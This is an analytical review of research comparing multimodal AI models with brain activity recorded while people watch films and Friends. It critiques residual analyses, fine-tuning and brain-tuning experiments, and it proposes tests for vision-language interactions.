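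The evidence for the gain in overall alignment is stronger, because Dong and Toneva compared the pre-trained and fine-tuned models directly. Both models received the same question and answer text, so the text alone cannot explain the gain. Fine-tuning could still have taught the model to make better use of that text. A correct answer often describes what is happening on screen, so a model that has learned to connect the answer with the scene may represent the event more clearly.

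Familiarity with the show is another possible cause. TVQA's questions often name characters, so fine-tuning gives the model many chances to connect those names with faces and voices. Madvil and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model answered 71% of "who" questions correctly from images alone, although some of those answers may have been guesses. The viewers also knew characters such as Ross and Phoebe, or soon learned who they were. Learning to recognise the characters would probably improve the model's match with the viewers' brain activity, and it would count as a connection between vision and language, not an interaction.

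In the earlier workshop version of the study, Dong and Toneva reported that fine-tuning did not improve the alignment of early and middle layers with brain regions thought to integrate modalities. In the later preprint, they reported the gain in the angular gyrus for these same layers. This discrepancy is another reason for caution. In both versions, the top layers matched the brain less well after fine-tuning.

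The results could be compatible if the workshop version averaged over several brain regions, which would hide a gain in only one. They could also differ because Dong and Toneva gave the model subtitles in their conference paper and sound in the preprint. If such a choice determines whether fine-tuning helps, the effect is not robust.

Dong and Toneva could find out whether the interaction is new by running the residual analysis on the pre-trained model with the same 400 clips and testing the difference between the models within each viewer. To test whether the question-answering task was responsible, they could also fine-tune a copy of the model on the same TV clips with its original objective of predicting hidden speech. That copy would learn about the characters without being trained to answer questions.

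## What a match with the brain can show about a multimodal model

Dong and Toneva draw conclusions about machine learning from their brain scores. They take their null result as a sign that current models fail to capture interactions, and the later gain in the angular gyrus as a reason to recommend fine-tuning. This reasoning depends on three assumptions:

- If the model formed interactions, the residual analysis would have detected them.
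- Other multimodal models resemble MERLOT Reserve in this respect.
- A model that matches the brain better also works more like the brain.

Later studies give reasons to doubt all three.

### Whether the null result means there are no interactions

The residual analysis would miss interactions between vision and language that are rare in the clips, that linear removal takes out, or that have no counterpart in a viewer's brain. As an example of the last kind, MERLOT Reserve learned from YouTube videos and might combine a presenter's gesture with a stock phrase to guess the next phrase. The null result would not rule this out.

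Subba Reddy Oota and colleagues report a positive finding in *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli*. They used recordings of the six Courtois NeuroMod participants watching feature films. They fitted their encoding models on *The Bourne Supremacy* and *The Wolf of Wall Street* and tested them on *Life*, a nature documentary, so no test clip had a near-copy in the training data. They studied ImageBind, which encodes pictures and sound separately, and TVLT, which processes them in a single encoder.

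Other researchers subtracted from each model's representation whatever separately trained video or speech models could linearly predict. They used outside models because a model trained on pictures and sound together may learn to infer the likely sound from a picture, so its vision-only representation can contain information about sound. Subtracting that representation, as Dong and Toneva did, could remove some of what joint training taught the model. But outside models differ in architecture and training data, so the remainder may include ordinary visual features that the outside model lacks.

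In the angular gyrus, removing video features from ImageBind's representation only partly lowered its score, and removing speech features did not lower it. For TVLT, removing either caused a small drop. Oota and colleagues conclude that the brain processes information beyond the single-modality features. But they removed only one modality at a time, so after they removed the video features, the sound could still predict brain activity.

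Predicting brain activity better than single-modality models do is not evidence that a multimodal model represents an interaction between modalities. ImageBind's combined representation, for example, is the picture vector joined end to end with the sound vector, and the picture vector is the same whatever the sound. The combined representation therefore cannot contain a feature such as the clash between a friendly face and unkind words. Yet it predicted activity in language regions significantly better than either the video models or the speech models did.

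*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, 2024) includes a test that comes closer. Seven epilepsy patients aged 4 to 19 watched a film or an episode of *Sesame Street* while 1,090 electrodes inside their brains recorded activity 2,000 times a second. The researchers paired each spoken word with the nearest frame, and each scene cut with the next sentence, then predicted the recordings from the features of various models. They divided each film into continuous stretches for training and testing, and corrected for multiple tests.

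They report an average of 141 sites of integration, or 13% of the total. This figure equals the mean of four counts from their two most lenient tests, which range from 60 to 218 sites:

- In one test, a site passes if any model with both modalities predicts it better than every single-modality model does. Simply joining a language model's features to a vision model's features can be enough.
- The other compares two vision encoders with the same architecture and training images, only one of which also learned from captions. Both receive only the frame, so a better score for the caption-trained encoder reflects a connection learned in training, not an interaction between this frame and this sentence. That encoder was also slightly better at classifying scenes from one of the films (73.9% against 71.0%), so it may simply have better visual features.

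The non-linear integration test is much stricter. A multimodal model must best predict a site's activity for both words and scene cuts, and it must also outperform two models that combine vision and language only linearly. Subramaniam and colleagues report in their text that 12 sites passed, or 1.1%, but their results table lists 28. The lower figure must be correct, because only 12 sites had met the earlier condition. Even at these sites, the best model may receive only one modality, because Subramaniam and colleagues count encoders trained on image-caption pairs as multimodal.

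Neither study directly contradicts Dong and Toneva, because neither tested MERLOT Reserve or removed both modalities from a joint representation. Dong and Toneva judge a model against brain regions they assume integrate vision and language. Subramaniam and colleagues do the reverse, using models they assume integrate the two to find where the brain does so.

One explanation for the null result is that people who are just watching a show may integrate vision and language too little for the test to detect. The patients were also just watching, so the 12 sites, if genuine, make this explanation less likely, though so few sites are weak evidence.

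### Whether other models behave the same way

Dong and Toneva list their use of one model and one dataset as a limitation. At the time, they had trouble finding comparable open models that learned from video, sound and text together.

A 2024 workshop study, *Vision and language representations in multimodal AI models*, tested a different kind of multimodal training by comparing purely visual models with models trained to match images to language. This training did not improve the match with visual, social or language regions of the brain during film viewing, and the language half of the vision-language model did worse than simple word-level vectors. These results count against a general claim that learning from vision makes a model's representation of language more brain-like. They are also in some tension with the caption-trained encoder's advantage at up to 218 electrodes, although an average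 over a whole region could hide a gain in a fifth of it.

Results for newer models are more positive. Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025), in *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs*, tested six large video models trained to follow written instructions. They gave the models 13 instructions, such as to summarise the story, and compared the resulting representations with brain recordings from four people watching films. The instruction-tuned models scored about 9% higher than prompted models without this tuning, 15% higher than older multimodal models and 20% higher than single-modality models.

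These groups also differ in size, architecture and training data, so Oota and colleagues do not attribute the gaps to instruction tuning. They get better evidence by comparing two models, InternVL and Qwen-2.5-VL, before and after tuning. Tuning improved the match with the brain at every layer of both models. InternVL's average gain was largest in the late layers, whereas Dong and Toneva's fine-tuning worsened the match in the top layers. The training task may explain this difference, since choosing among five answers is much narrower than following varied instructions.

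They also repeated something close to Dong and Toneva's first comparison, by giving one model, Qwen-2.5-Omni, different inputs. The scores below are correlations divided by the noise ceiling:

| Input | Language regions | Visual regions | Auditory regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and sound | 0.685 | 0.689 | 0.681 |
| Video only | 0.615 | 0.629 | 0.629 |
| Sound only | 0.545 | 0.521 | 0.560 |

Adding video to the sound raised the score in language regions by 0.14, which agrees with Dong and Toneva's finding. But it also raised the score in auditory regions by 0.12, and video alone predicted these regions better than sound alone did. As with the soundtrack and V1, this is probably because pictures and sound correlate. That correlation may also explain part of the gain in language regions.

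Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing*, varied the clip length from 3 to 24 seconds. As the clips got longer, Qwen-2.5-Omni's score rose from 0.67 to 0.943, and that of a second multimodal model, DATE, rose from 0.67 to 0.894. Video-only models improved only from 0.58 to 0.621, though they were much smaller. In Qwen-2.5-Omni, the benefit of adding sound to video grew from 0.056 to 0.129.

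In Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues' study, scores for the angular gyrus tended to be highest with clips of 18 to 24 seconds. Dong and Toneva's clips lasted 35 seconds, so a lack of context probably does not explain their null result. Their model received only seven frames per clip, compared with 30 for the longest clips in the other study. But when Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues fixed the rate at one frame per second, scores changed by only about 0.03 to 0.06.

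Prompts made an even bigger difference than sound. Asking the model about the story raised its score by up to 0.226, although the viewers never saw the prompts. The representation came from the words the model generated in reply, so the match may come partly from the model putting the plot into words. Dong and Toneva's TVQA test had a similar problem.

The newer models therefore match the brain better and benefit from having both inputs. But neither study removed both single-modality representations and tested what was left, so it is still unclear whether these models form the interactions that Dong and Toneva looked for.

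### Whether a better match means a shared mechanism

In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, an essay for *The Transmitter*, Toneva (2026) warns that high brain scores can mislead. Her example is language models trained only on text, which can predict activity in auditory cortex. Words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so a model that tracks the number of letters can predict the auditory cortex's response to the sounds without sharing any mechanism with it. When her team located and disrupted the model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in auditory cortex.

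Removing the same kind of information with a regression had a weaker effect. In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023), removing the number of letters lowered scores in early auditory cortex by more than 30% for both text and speech models. The gap is consistent with linear removal leaving much of a feature behind, though the two results come from different procedures. Disrupting a model, by contrast, may also damage other information, so a good control is an equally large disruption that spares word length.

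Toneva writes that her team caught the error only because the field understands auditory cortex fairly well. Neuroscientists know much less about what the angular gyrus does, so a similar shortcut there would be harder to spot.

Brain scores also distinguish poorly between models. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with recordings of ten people watching three-second clips. They counted a model as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval. For most visual regions, several models tied, despite differences in architecture, training data and objective. With linear regression, the method Dong and Toneva used, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did, or better. A score near the noise ceiling, such as Qwen-2.5-Omni's 0.943, is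 therefore weak evidence that a model works like a brain.

Höfling and colleagues propose a further test. Each brain region has a characteristic pattern of similarity to other regions, and a model of that region should reproduce it. For a representation $\phi$ and brain regions $\psi^1,\dots,\psi^N$, the pattern is

$$\alpha(\phi)=\big[M(\phi,\psi^1),\,M(\phi,\psi^2),\,\dots,\,M(\phi,\psi^N)\big]$$

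where $M$ is the alignment score. They compute this pattern for a model layer, then for the same region in another person's brain, and correlate the two. These patterns were highly consistent between people, but every model fell short of that consistency. Models with equivalent scores also had quite different patterns.

This criticism applies less to Dong and Toneva's comparisons within one model than to rankings of different models. But their joint representation improved predictions everywhere from V1 to the angular gyrus, which is a reason to check its pattern. They could do this with their existing recordings.

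Changing the model itself could show what produces its match with the brain. In *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, Merlin and Toneva altered language models to investigate whether predicting the next word is necessary for brain alignment or merely sufficient. Dong and Toneva changed only the input. Withholding the frames removes plain visual information, connections and interactions at once, so a drop in the score does not show which of these mattered.

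To isolate interactions, they could combine each of two faces, $v_1$ and $v_2$, with each of two spoken lines, $l_1$ and $l_2$. If $h(v,l)$ is the model's vector at the MASK token, they would compute

$$d=h(v_1,l_1)-h(v_1,l_2)-h(v_2,l_1)+h(v_2,l_2)$$

If the model only adds a contribution from the face to a contribution from the words, the contributions cancel and $d=0$. A nonlinear network will rarely give exactly zero, so researchers would need to check whether $d$ points in a similar direction for many pairs of faces and lines. This test needs no brain data, so it could reveal interactions that the residual analysis missed.

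Researchers could then suppress that direction inside the model while it processes *Friends*, and suppress random directions of the same size as a control. If suppressing that direction reduced the match with the angular gyrus more than suppressing the random ones did, the interaction would be contributing to the match, though the brain might still compute it differently.

### Using brain data to improve models

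Dong and Toneva propose fine-tuning models on tasks that require inference across vision and language, which they call a "promising and sufficient approach". "Sufficient" is too strong given the problems with their fine-tuning experiment, and TVQA is a poor example of such a task. They also hope for datasets that truly require both modalities.

Dong and Toneva also propose using brain recordings to find clips that require integration and building a harder benchmark from them, but they don't describe a procedure. One could look for clips where activity in the angular gyrus differs from what single-modality representations predict, but with one noisy brain image per clip, such a difference could have many causes. It would be cheaper to show people each clip without the sound or without the picture and see whether they still understand it, much as Madvil and colleagues did with TVQA. Brain data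 would be most useful for forms of integration that people can't easily report.

A more direct approach is brain-tuning, or training a model to predict brain recordings. Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025), in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, did this with TVLT, using recordings of the same six people watching *Friends*. They chose the superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in understanding social interaction. They tuned a separate copy of the model for each viewer, using the first three seasons (about 68,000 brain images), and measured its brain alignment on the fourth.

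They also trained another copy of TVLT on the same episodes using its original objective, a kind of control that Dong and Toneva's fine-tuning experiment lacked. Brain-tuning significantly improved the match with the superior temporal sulcus and with one of two neighbouring regions. The control copy showed no significant change, so exposure to *Friends* doesn't explain the gain.

The brain-tuned models also became better at detecting sarcasm in sitcom clips, even when Policzer and colleagues excluded clips from *Friends*. The models did not improve at predicting sentiment or emotion in YouTube videos of people talking to the camera. Policzer and colleagues infer that the benefit may be limited to material similar to the training episodes. But the tasks also differ, so the models may have failed to improve because of the kind of judgement required, not the setting.

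Sarcasm is a natural test for multimodal interactions, but tone of voice alone is often enough to detect it. Policzer and colleagues report no sarcasm scores for sound or video alone, so the improvement could come from better use of just one of them. Withholding each input in turn, as Dong and Toneva did, would help to show whether it does.
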